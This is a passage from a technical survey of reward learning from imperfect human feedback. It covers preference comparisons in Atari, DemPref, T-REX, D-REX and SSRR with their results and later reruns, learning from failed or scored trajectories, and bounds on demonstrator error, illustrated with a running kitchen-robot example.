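In further tests with simulated answers, the researchers removed one part of the system at a time. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely, because the early clips had covered only part of what mattered. A teaching record that stops after the first clumsy attempts is likely to be incomplete in the same way. Comparing single frames instead of clips also worked much worse for the same number of answers. Choosing the pairs on which several copies of the network disagreed most was meant to reduce the number of questions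 needed, but it made performance worse on some tasks.

### What demonstrations added in Atari

A person can only compare what the agent has done. If a game gives no points until the player has made a long series of correct moves, clips from early in training all look equally bad, and the person's comparisons carry almost no information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) named this as one of two weaknesses of comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The other was that people give feedback slowly, at only a few hundred bits per hour.

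"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" combined preference comparisons with demonstrations from an expert game tester, using three to nine episodes for each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations, then improved its play with a reward learned from comparisons between clips. One variant also created labels automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better. Most experiments simulated the human's answers from the game score, with up to 6,800 answers per run.

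Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

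The demonstrator's own scores explain some of the exceptions:

| Game | Demonstrator's average score | 6,800 comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

In the racing game Enduro, the agent drove far better than the demonstrator, and the demonstrations lowered its score. The score recovered when Ibarz and colleagues gradually reduced the pressure to imitate, but the same change made the agent do worse in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where it depended on the demonstrations. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because they always marked the demonstrator's clips as better, even though she never used the best strategy, which is to send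 the ball through a gap to get behind the wall.

Pong is the most encouraging case for non-expert teachers. The demonstrator lost on average, but the agent still learned to win almost every point, because learning from comparisons of play doesn't require assuming that the demonstrator played well.

Feedback from real annotators worked clearly worse than simulated feedback in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs, and they also tried to help the agent learn. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. From comparisons, the learner infers what annotators reward, which may include their ideas about how to teach it.

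### One demonstration, then questions

A person who teaches a physical robot cannot answer thousands of questions. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) proposed DemPref for this case in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Someone first lists the features that might matter, such as the distance to the goal and the height of the arm. The robot then uses a Boltzmann model of the demonstrations to estimate which feature weights are likely, and asks for comparisons to narrow them down.

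In simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons gave as good an estimate of the reward weights as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were better than one for landing but worse for the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce. The poorer demonstrations raised the probability assigned to the wrong weights, though using them was still better than using none.

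Fifteen people then trained a real arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each used both IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and fifteen comparisons. They thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred using DemPref (p = 0.02 for both). Robots trained with IRL often gave the obstacle so much weight that they never reached for the goal. People did not find DemPref easier to use, and some complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. Since nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone, the study shows only that fifteen comparisons helped more than four extra demonstrations from people who struggled with the controls.

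Bıyık and colleagues later found a fault in how DemPref chose its questions. The method selected pairs of trajectories for which the person's answer was hardest to predict. Two identical trajectories meet this criterion perfectly, but comparing them provides no information. They replaced the criterion with expected information gain, which also accounts for how sure the person will be of the answer. Participants found the new questions easier to answer in two simulated tasks (15 people) and with the real arm (12 people).

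They also prove that a robot learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations before asking questions as by doing the reverse. By the chain rule, the total information gained is the information in the demonstrations plus whatever the answers add. The two orders differ only in which questions the robot asks, and it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstrations. This is certain for a single question. With several, the robot picks each one without planning ahead, which does not always produce the best series, so the result is more a sound rule of thumb than a guarantee. In simulations of four tasks, starting with demonstrations was consistently but only slightly better.

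Bǎtrı̂neanu (2022), in *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same order with adversarial IRL, a model-free method, on two simple control problems. The demonstrations and answers were simulated, and the benefit depended heavily on the environment and on the number and kind of demonstrations.

### Language models

The largest current use of this order is in training language models. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, then collect comparisons between answers the model has written. Here the prompt is the starting state and the answer is the trajectory. Bıyık describes preference-based learning as the standard technique for aligning such models with human preferences in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. For general-purpose robots, the standard practice is still to collect hundreds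 of expert demonstrations for each new task.

Developers can also collect comparisons between answers from other sources, such as people or other models. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that comparisons of the model's own answers worked better for mathematics and coding, where an answer is objectively right or wrong, while comparisons of answers from other sources worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations, where people may reasonably disagree. With the same total number of answers, a mixture of the two did better than either alone.

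One possible explanation is that a model's own stories are too similar for comparisons to provide much information, while its own mathematical mistakes are what it needs to correct. This would fit the Atari results, where comparisons helped most when they covered what the agent was currently doing and least when all its attempts looked alike.

Such experiments need the same judge for both kinds of answers, or a difference between judges could be mistaken for a difference between sources. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses one model, PairRM, instead of people to label all the pairs. This makes the comparison fair, but the language model then learns PairRM's preferences, which reflect what people want only as well as PairRM does.

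## Ranked trajectories: learning from which attempt was better

Christiano and colleagues needed a person to answer questions throughout the agent's training. A teacher can instead rank the attempts once, from worst to best, after they are all over. Twelve ranked attempts give 66 pairwise comparisons, and none of them has to be a good attempt.

If an IRL algorithm treats bad attempts as expert demonstrations, it looks for a reward under which those attempts score well. With a ranking, it instead looks for a reward that gives each attempt a higher return than the ones ranked below it. Such a reward may give its highest return to a trajectory nobody has produced yet.

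### Three bad attempts

Suppose the kitchen robot can stop anywhere, and the table is 3 metres from the counter. The teacher's reward is 1 point for every metre the cup ends up closer to the table, minus 1 point for every second it spends over the desk. The robot makes three attempts:

| Attempt | Metres closer to the table | Seconds over the desk | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 4 | −4 |
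| Middle | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Best | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The learner is given the two features and the ranking, but not the returns. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The worst and middle attempts differ only in distance, so the weight on distance must be positive. The middle and best attempts differ only in time over the desk, so the weight on time must be negative. So a perfect attempt (3 metres, 0 seconds) scores higher than all three under every reward that fits the ranking. An algorithm that matched the average features of the same attempts would aim to move the cup 0.67 metres and hold it over the laptop for 3.67 seconds.

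The ranking determines the signs of the weights but not their sizes. If reaching the table earns 3 points and the only route takes two seconds over the desk, the trip totals 1 point when each of those seconds subtracts 1, and −1 when each subtracts 2. Both rewards fit the ranking, but under the second the robot should stay at the counter.

Suppose we replace one feature, so that the learner measures how far the cup ends up from the counter instead of how much closer it is to the table. The values in the three attempts are still 0, 1 and 1, so the weights have the same signs as before. But this feature keeps growing beyond the table. If a hallway continues in a straight line to a point 9 metres from the counter, the robot will carry the cup past the table to the far end. The cup is then 6 metres from the table, and the true return is −3, which is worse than the best of the bad attempts. The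 learner could not detect this problem from the ranking because no attempt had gone past the table.

### Ranked experts

Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* that expert behaviour can fail to reveal large differences in reward. Similarly, perfect demonstrations did not show the size of the desk penalty. Ranking worse attempts can reveal such differences in reward.

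Their method sorts demonstrators into ranks and looks for feature weights that separate neighbouring ranks by the widest possible margin. They tested it on a grid whose even rows were better than its odd rows, although the optimal policy did not show this. With four ranks of policies, the method did at least 20% better than an algorithm that learned from the optimal policy alone. They also ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by how little time the drivers spent without a passenger. The learned reward was high at the airport, even though the best drivers did not go there very often. The only evidence for the taxi result is that the high-value places look plausible.

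Castro wrote the paper in 2011, and a conference rejected it. He posted it almost unchanged in 2019 after Daniel Brown, a student working on IRL in Texas, asked how to cite the proof.

### T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replaced hand-written features with a neural network. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), has four steps:

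1. Someone ranks a set of trajectories from worst to best. The method needs only the states, not the actions.
2. The program repeatedly picks two trajectories and cuts a short segment from each. It labels the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one.
3. A network that assigns a reward to each state learns to predict these labels under the Bradley–Terry model.
4. An agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the network's reward.

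The loss in step 3 is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to each label, where a segment's return is the sum of the network's rewards over that segment. Cutting a dozen trajectories into segments yields thousands of training pairs, but some labels are wrong because a good attempt can contain a bad stretch. Step 3 requires no interaction with the environment, and step 4 requires no model of it if the reinforcement learning algorithm is model-free.

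Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to run forward. To get bad demonstrations, they trained an agent on the true reward, saved it at regular intervals and recorded one attempt by each saved version. They then kept only the worst attempts, in stages that contained progressively better ones. The table gives the distance travelled:

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by time | Agent trained on true reward |
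|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX beat the best demonstration at every stage. GAIL, which trains an agent to imitate demonstrations, reached only 7.4 in the first stage of HalfCheetah. On Ant, the learned reward correlated less well with the true reward, and in the second stage the agent did far worse than the best demonstration.

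Ranking the attempts by time, on the assumption that later ones were better, required no labels and usually worked about as well as the true ranking. This worked because the agent making the attempts was learning from the true reward. In a teaching record, the agent learns from the teacher's signals instead, so the order of its attempts can't contain more information about the task than those signals did.

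T-REX also tolerated some ranking errors. When Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring attempts in the Hopper ranking, the results held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

### Atari games and human rankings

Brown and colleagues used twelve attempts by a partly trained agent at each of eight Atari games. They ranked the attempts by the true score, then repeated the experiment with rankings from paid online workers, who watched pairs of videos and chose the better player. Six workers judged each pair, and the most common answer became the label.

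| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

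T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. These scores come from the best of three training runs, and a teacher who cannot measure the true score could not tell which run was best.

An agent can also score highly with an inaccurate learned reward. In Q\*bert the learned reward predicted the scores of new attempts poorly, but the agent found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge for points, which none of the demonstrations had shown. In Pong the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. As in the hallway problem, the reward favoured something that is not the goal, though longer games may well be a sign of better play among players who lose quickly.

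T-REX also worked with attempts by human beginners, ranked by score, in three of five games. In Video Pinball, it scored 20,000, while the best human attempt scored 4,210. T-REX failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals at once.

### D-REX

T-REX requires a person to rank the attempts, unless the order in which they were made can serve as the ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes this step. Its method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations, which is known as behavioural cloning. It then runs this policy with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level ε, the robot makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise follows the policy. D-REX ranks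 the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top, and passes them to T-REX.

This assumes that the clone does better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. Brown and colleagues checked the assumption against the true reward on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and it nearly always held on average.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in all of these nine tasks except Pong. The HalfCheetah robot scored 973 after learning from a single demonstration that scored 188. The scores are again from the best of three training runs.

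In the Atari version, the agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected a tiny reward for every moment it stayed alive. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added four trajectories per game in which the player does nothing, and ranked them last.

### When a learner can beat its demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learned policy then earns more than the average demonstration if

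J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

J* is the best possible expected return and J_D is the demonstrations' average return, both under the true reward. ε_Φ is the largest difference between the optimal and learned policies in the discounted total of any feature. ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so no return can exceed 100. Suppose also that the best policy earns 100, the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.05 in any state, and ε_Φ is 1. The right-hand side of the condition is then 11, so the condition guarantees an improvement on a demonstrator who earns 80 but not on one who earns 95.

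The explainer *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* points out that a single large error can make the condition impossible to meet. In this example, an error of 0.5 in one state raises the right-hand side to 101, even if neither policy ever visits that state. No demonstrator can be that far below the best policy. The learner may still do better than its demonstrator, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A teacher also cannot check the condition without knowing the true reward.

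The condition does not include rankings, so they can help only by reducing the error in the reward. Brown and colleagues estimate that each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove 99% of them. But comparisons from one ranking are not independent. A ranking of twelve attempts gives 66 comparisons, and the 11 between neighbours determine the other 55.

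### SSRR

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the gaps between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show why this might matter. Take three trajectories and hold the returns of the least and most noisy ones fixed. D-REX's loss is then smallest when the return of the middle one is exactly halfway between them. This is true whether its noise level is 50% or 1%, although 1% noise may hardly affect the robot. (A real network cannot set the return of each trajectory separately, so the halfway point is a tendency rather than a fixed outcome.)

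Their method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), estimates how performance falls as noise increases:

1. Adversarial IRL learns a first policy and a first reward from the demonstrations.
2. The program adds noise to the policy and scores the resulting trajectories with the first reward.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve with four parameters to these scores, which gives an expected return for each noise level.
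4. A new reward network learns to give each trajectory the return on the curve, and an agent learns from that network.

Chen and colleagues justified the S-shape by adding noise to fully trained agents in ten tasks, where such curves fitted the true returns almost perfectly. They also changed how step 1 works. In their variant, Noisy-AIRL, the policy already acts with noise while the first reward is being learned, so that the reward is more reliable for clumsy behaviour. The table shows how well the final rewards correlated with the true one, depending on the source of the noisy trajectories and the method that learned from them:

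| Robot | Clone, D-REX | Clone, SSRR | Noisy-AIRL, D-REX | Noisy-AIRL, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

For Hopper, most of the improvement came from better trajectories, not from the curve. For Ant, neither change helped much without the other.

The final policies scored 2.6 to 3.3 times as much as the best demonstration. But Chen and colleagues trained five rewards for each method and used the one that correlated best with the true reward, which again requires knowing the true reward. A real robot arm also learned a topspin table tennis stroke from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, and its successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

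*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) argues that copies spoiled by random noise do not represent every way of doing a task badly. It tests other systematic ways of spoiling a trajectory and reports rewards that are at least as accurate.

### Does the gain come from the data or the assumption?

D-REX and SSRR can outperform a demonstrator without asking anyone to compare trajectories. The gain has to come from the assumption that noise makes behaviour worse. Unless the environment contains clues to the reward, the noisy trajectories add no information about it beyond what is in the demonstrations, just as the robot's own attempts add none beyond the human data in a complete teaching record.

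Cui, Liu and colleagues, in *Aux-AIRL*, analysed why SSRR succeeds and proposed a simpler method that needs only one optimisation step. According to Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, the analysis found that SSRR does better than its demonstrations mainly because it forces the reward to extrapolate in the direction of "noise is worse", rather than because of the reward's specific form.

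The original cup task shows what this assumption can and cannot do. Suppose the teacher always reaches the table but absent-mindedly crosses the desk in 30% of her demonstrations. A clone that copies these frequencies takes the aisle 70% of the time, and fully random moves bring this down to 50%. The aisle is therefore more common in the less noisy trajectories, so D-REX learns to favour it. The robot then takes the aisle every time, for a return of 2 compared with the teacher's average of 1.7. (A clone that always made her most common move would achieve the same without learning a reward.)

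If she crosses the desk every time, fully random moves reduce desk crossings from 100% to 50%. D-REX then learns that crossing the desk is good, and the robot repeats her mistake. Ranking by noise can correct a mistake that the teacher makes less often than a random robot would, but it reinforces one that she makes more often. A human ranking that placed the aisle route above the desk route would correct the mistake in both cases.

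D-REX therefore still uses the demonstrations as an expert set and the noisy trajectories as contrast samples. Brown and colleagues describe two older IRL methods that compare demonstrations with random trajectories as special cases of D-REX with a single noise level.

One reply is that the demonstrations still matter, because they determine which behaviour the noise degrades. Brown and colleagues tested this by training agents with a reward of 1 for every moment they stayed alive, which ignores the demonstrations. These agents scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where D-REX scored 248 and 801. But they beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so D-REX's success in those three games is weak evidence that it learned from the demonstrations.

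Li and colleagues accept the assumption and try to learn more from it. They treat the difference between two noise levels as a measure of the difference in return, and train the network to represent segments with similar noise levels similarly. The network also scores each move in the context of the moves around it. To support their method, they prove that two policies that act almost alike must have similar returns. The converse does not hold. In the cup task, for example, going to the shelf and going to the sink are different policies with the same return.

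The objection is weaker against T-REX when people rank the attempts, because each label then contains a human judgement about the task. But T-REX relies on a similar assumption when it ranks attempts by time.

### Later reruns

Li and colleagues also reran D-REX and SSRR. They averaged three training runs instead of reporting the best one, and used their own demonstrations. For D-REX, the results compare as follows:

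| Task | Original best demonstration | Original D-REX | Rerun best demonstration | Rerun D-REX | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | 1,129 | 1,724 | 4,956 |
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 1,319 | 1,316 | 2,073 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,092 | 4,675 | 6,157 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 230 | 234 | 262 |
| Pong | 14 | −10 | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 875 | 21,934 | 125,903 |
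| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 780 | 773 | 995 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 880 | 806 | 1,641 |

D-REX originally beat the best demonstration in seven of these eight tasks, but in the rerun it did so in only four, and only narrowly in Breakout. The Q\*bert scores mean little because both methods exploit a known loophole in the game.

SSRR also scored lower from demonstrations of similar quality, with 1,477 instead of 3,298 on Hopper and 1,991 instead of 2,853 on HalfCheetah. Part of the difference may come from using a different reinforcement learning algorithm and from how Chen and colleagues had selected their rewards. Li and colleagues could not get meaningful results from SSRR on Atari.

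Their own method outperformed both, and beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. They had an interest in that result, but the reruns still suggest that the early papers overstated how reliably noise-based rankings lead to better behaviour than the demonstrations. In 2026, a counterexample to ranking-based estimators added a theoretical reason to doubt rankings.

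## Trajectories with a known quality: failures, scores and bounds on error

A ranking shows which attempts were better, but not whether any of them was good. A teacher can supply this information by labelling an attempt a success or a failure, scoring it, or stating how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

Suppose the robot knows that the cup belongs in one of eight places, all equally likely, and that the teacher labels an attempt a success only if the cup ends up in the right one. The robot starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A success label removes all 3. A failure label rules out one place and leaves seven, so it supplies only log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Since an attempt succeeds with probability 1/8, its label supplies about 0.54 bits on average.

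Labels give the robot more information here than comparisons that force a choice. When the robot tries two places and the teacher must pick the better attempt, she has to guess if both were wrong. Her answer supplies 0.25 bits on average, while labels on both attempts supply 1.06. Letting her answer "about equal" removes the difference, because in this example that answer means both attempts failed.

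The failure label supplies so little information because the learner had already assigned failure a high probability. If the learner assigns probability q to success, a success label supplies −log₂ q bits and a failure label −log₂(1 − q). Suppose the robot leaves a cup in each of four places, and the teacher calls this a success if one of the four is right. A failure then rules out half the candidates and supplies 1 bit, as much as a success. With seven cups, a failure would supply 3 bits and a success only 0.19. A failure is therefore most informative when the attempt would have succeeded under most of the rewards the learner still considers likely, which is seldom true of the first clumsy attempts in a teaching record.

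The teacher can also say how an attempt failed. Brown and colleagues describe a 2011 method by Grollman and Billard that learns from people's failed attempts at a task, provided someone first sorts them into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. If the eight places lie in a row and the robot stops at the fourth, an answer of "too short", "too far" or "right" gives 1.41 bits on average, compared with 0.54 for "right" or "wrong".

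### Learning from failed demonstrations

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum entropy IRL to use two sets of demonstrations, one of successes and one of failures. The learned policy must match the average features of the successes, as before, and it earns a bonus for differing from the failures. The program solves

maximise H(π) + Σₖ θₖzₖ − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

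subject to μₖ(π) = μₖ(successes) and μₖ(π) − μₖ(failures) = zₖ for every feature k.

H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions given the states so far, and μₖ is the average amount of feature k in an attempt. zₖ is the difference from the failures in feature k, and θₖ is the weight the program puts on that difference. The last term, with constant λ, stops these weights from growing without limit.

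In the solution, the reward for each feature is the sum of two parts. The first part comes from the successes, and the program adjusts it step by step as in ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The second part comes from the failures and equals (μₖ(π) − μₖ(failures)) / λ. Suppose every failed attempt crosses the desk, the current policy does so half the time, and λ is 1. The failures then contribute 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to the desk's reward.

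A failed attempt may still be right in some respects. If the failed attempts all end at the table and the current policy gets there a third of the time, the formula wrongly gives the table a weight of −0.67. This error disappears as the policy learns from the successes to reach the table, because the difference between how often the policy and the failed attempts get there shrinks to zero. To limit the error until then, the program starts with a large λ, which gives the failures almost no effect, and lowers it at each step. Osa and colleagues summarise this as finding good weights for the successes first and for the failures afterwards.

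Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. The successes came from a policy optimal for one reward and the failures from a policy optimal for another, such as a reward for collisions. With demonstrations from five starting positions, the method earned more of the true reward than ordinary maximum entropy IRL, even when the failures also reached the target. When the failures were simply collisions, the advantage remained with successes from 2,000 starting positions and failures from only five.

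The learned rewards suggest why. Ordinary IRL learned a flat reward around the obstacle because the successes never went there, while the new method used the failures to learn a low reward there. Perfect demonstrations in the cup task leave out the same kind of information, since they don't show how bad it is to cross the desk.

The researchers also recorded 47 trajectories of an expert steering a real telepresence robot politely around people. For safety, they collected the 59 failures in a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward for politeness, so they fitted one reward to each set of trajectories and used the two rewards to generate new demonstrations. The method again did better than ordinary IRL, but the test shows only that it can recover a reward that another IRL program produced.

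In all these experiments, the failures came from behaviour that competently pursued the wrong goal. A deliberate collision shows clearly what to avoid. A teaching record consists mostly of sincere attempts that went wrong, which show this less clearly because they may fail in one respect and succeed in many others.

The method also needs successes and a model of where actions lead. Without successes, it can only move away from what failed, so in the eight-place example the robot would have to fail in seven different places to identify the right one. A neural-network version in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has both requirements. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) removes the second with a model-free method that turns each failure into a constraint on the reward,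 but it still uses the failures alongside successful demonstrations. *TW-CRL* (2025) also learns from both successes and failures, and it uses the timing of events within an attempt.

Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a classifier to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from past failures, and use this measure as a frequent extra reward. They study ordinary reinforcement learning with rare rewards. The failures help the agent learn, but the environment's reward still defines the task.

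### Scores

A score can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) have the expert score trajectories of any quality instead of demonstrating the task. In *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning*, El Asri, Piot and colleagues use one overall score per trajectory and point out that an expert can score a system's existing logs long after they were recorded. Their algorithm is related to least-squares regression, which here means choosing the reward whose predicted returns are closest to the scores.

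Scores can also determine the sizes of the weights, which the ranking of the three bad attempts did not. In those attempts, the cup moved 0, 1 and 1 metres closer to the table and spent 4, 4 and 3 seconds over the desk. If the teacher scores them −4, −3 and −2, the regression gives weights of 1 for distance and −1 for time. The robot can then work out that moving the cup 3 metres closer is worth two seconds over the desk, since the total score is 1.

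A teacher is more likely to give stars than exact returns. If she gives the attempts 1, 2 and 3 stars and the learner allows for an unknown starting point on her scale, it still finds weights of 1 and −1. But if she gives the last attempt 4 stars because it pleased her, her ranking stays the same while the weight on time becomes −2, so the same trip appears to lose a point and the robot stays at the counter. The learner can infer the size of the weights from scores only if equal steps on her scale represent equal differences in reward.

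Burchfiel and colleagues report that their method tolerates errors in the scores. They also learned a reward in an environment with unknown transitions and transferred it to an agent in a new environment. Regression on scores can therefore learn a reward without expert demonstrations or a model of the environment, although it needs an expert to score the trajectories. Burchfiel and colleagues also prove that finding a policy that produces the most informative trajectories to score is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

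Other methods don't need a score for every trajectory. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles* (2020) learns from a supplied profile of how optimal the data are, and reports that some noise in the profile does little harm.

### When the learner fails

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses "failure" in a different sense. It applies IRL to the answers of language models already trained with feedback, to find out what reward the training instilled. A failure here is a pair of answers that the learned reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. The mistake is the learner's, and both answers may be good.

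They trained small language models to avoid toxic language and collected 20,000 pairs of answers for each model family. Each pair had one answer from the original model and one from the detoxified model, and they labelled the detoxified model's answer as better without asking anyone to compare them. Their reward has a main part that learns from all pairs and a correction that learns only from the failures and has to separate the two answers more clearly.

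When they retrained a model with the resulting reward, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the original training reward. The version that finds failures from the learned scores alone also classified toxic text better. But its reward was further from the true one, at a distance of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for standard maximum entropy IRL. Only the version that used true toxicity labels to find failures came closer, at 0.63. The paper's text is inconsistent with its table, because it lists the version without labels as having the lowest distance.

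Patel and colleagues prove that stricter constraints on the failures shrink the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that the learned reward can't move further from the truth. The set does shrink, but a false constraint would shrink it too. If two answers are equally good, requiring a gap between them removes the true reward from the set.

### Bounds on error, with one expert

The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards that fit the data under stated assumptions. For a single perfect demonstrator, it contains every reward that makes her behaviour optimal. In the cup task, the penalty for crossing the desk could therefore be any positive number.

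Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) add weaker demonstrators to the perfect one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. For each weaker demonstrator, the learner knows an upper bound ξ on how much the value of the expert's policy exceeds the value of the weaker policy in any state. Suppose a second person carries the cup over the desk to the table, and the learner knows that this loses her at most 1.5 points. The expert earns 2 and she earns 2 minus the desk penalty, so the penalty is at most 1.5.

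From this, the robot can infer what to do if a chair blocks the way from the aisle to the table, which it could not learn from any number of perfect demonstrations. Crossing the desk to reach the table earns at least 0.5 points, so it is better than leaving the cup on the shelf, which earns 0.

A weaker demonstrator helps only if she does something the expert never does and her bound is small enough to rule out some reward functions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, no policy can fall short of the best one by more than 20 points, so a bound of 20 adds nothing. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the feasible set takes more data with several demonstrators than with one. Their method still needs the expert to show which actions are best, because the bounds only limit how much worse the other actions can be.

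### Bounds on error, without an expert

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep the bounds without using an expert. They describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure d, which gives the share of time she spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Her average reward is the sum of r(s, a) × d(s, a) over all combinations, written r·d. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

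If demonstrator k falls short of the best behaviour by at most εₖ, the reward must satisfy

r·d′ − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ, for every possible behaviour d′.

These conditions are linear in r, so standard linear programming can handle them. The feasible set consists of the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's conditions.

Kim and colleagues call this approach model-free because it uses no probabilistic model of how people make mistakes. The basic version still requires a model of where actions lead. A second version uses recorded transitions instead and replaces the conditions with penalties for breaking them, so it is also model-free in the usual sense.

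A task with a single decision shows how the bounds combine. The robot puts the cup on the table, on the shelf or in the sink, and only the table earns a reward. Ann and Ben each put it on the table half the time. The rest of the time, Ann puts it on the shelf and Ben puts it in the sink. Each loses 0.5 on average, and someone declares 0.5 as the bound for both.

| Only rewarded place | Ann's loss | Ben's loss | Fits both bounds |
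|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| shelf | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| sink | 1 | 0.5 | no |

Ann's bound alone leaves the table and the shelf as possibilities, and Ben's leaves the table and the sink. Together, the two bounds leave only the table, even though neither Ann nor Ben is very good at the task.

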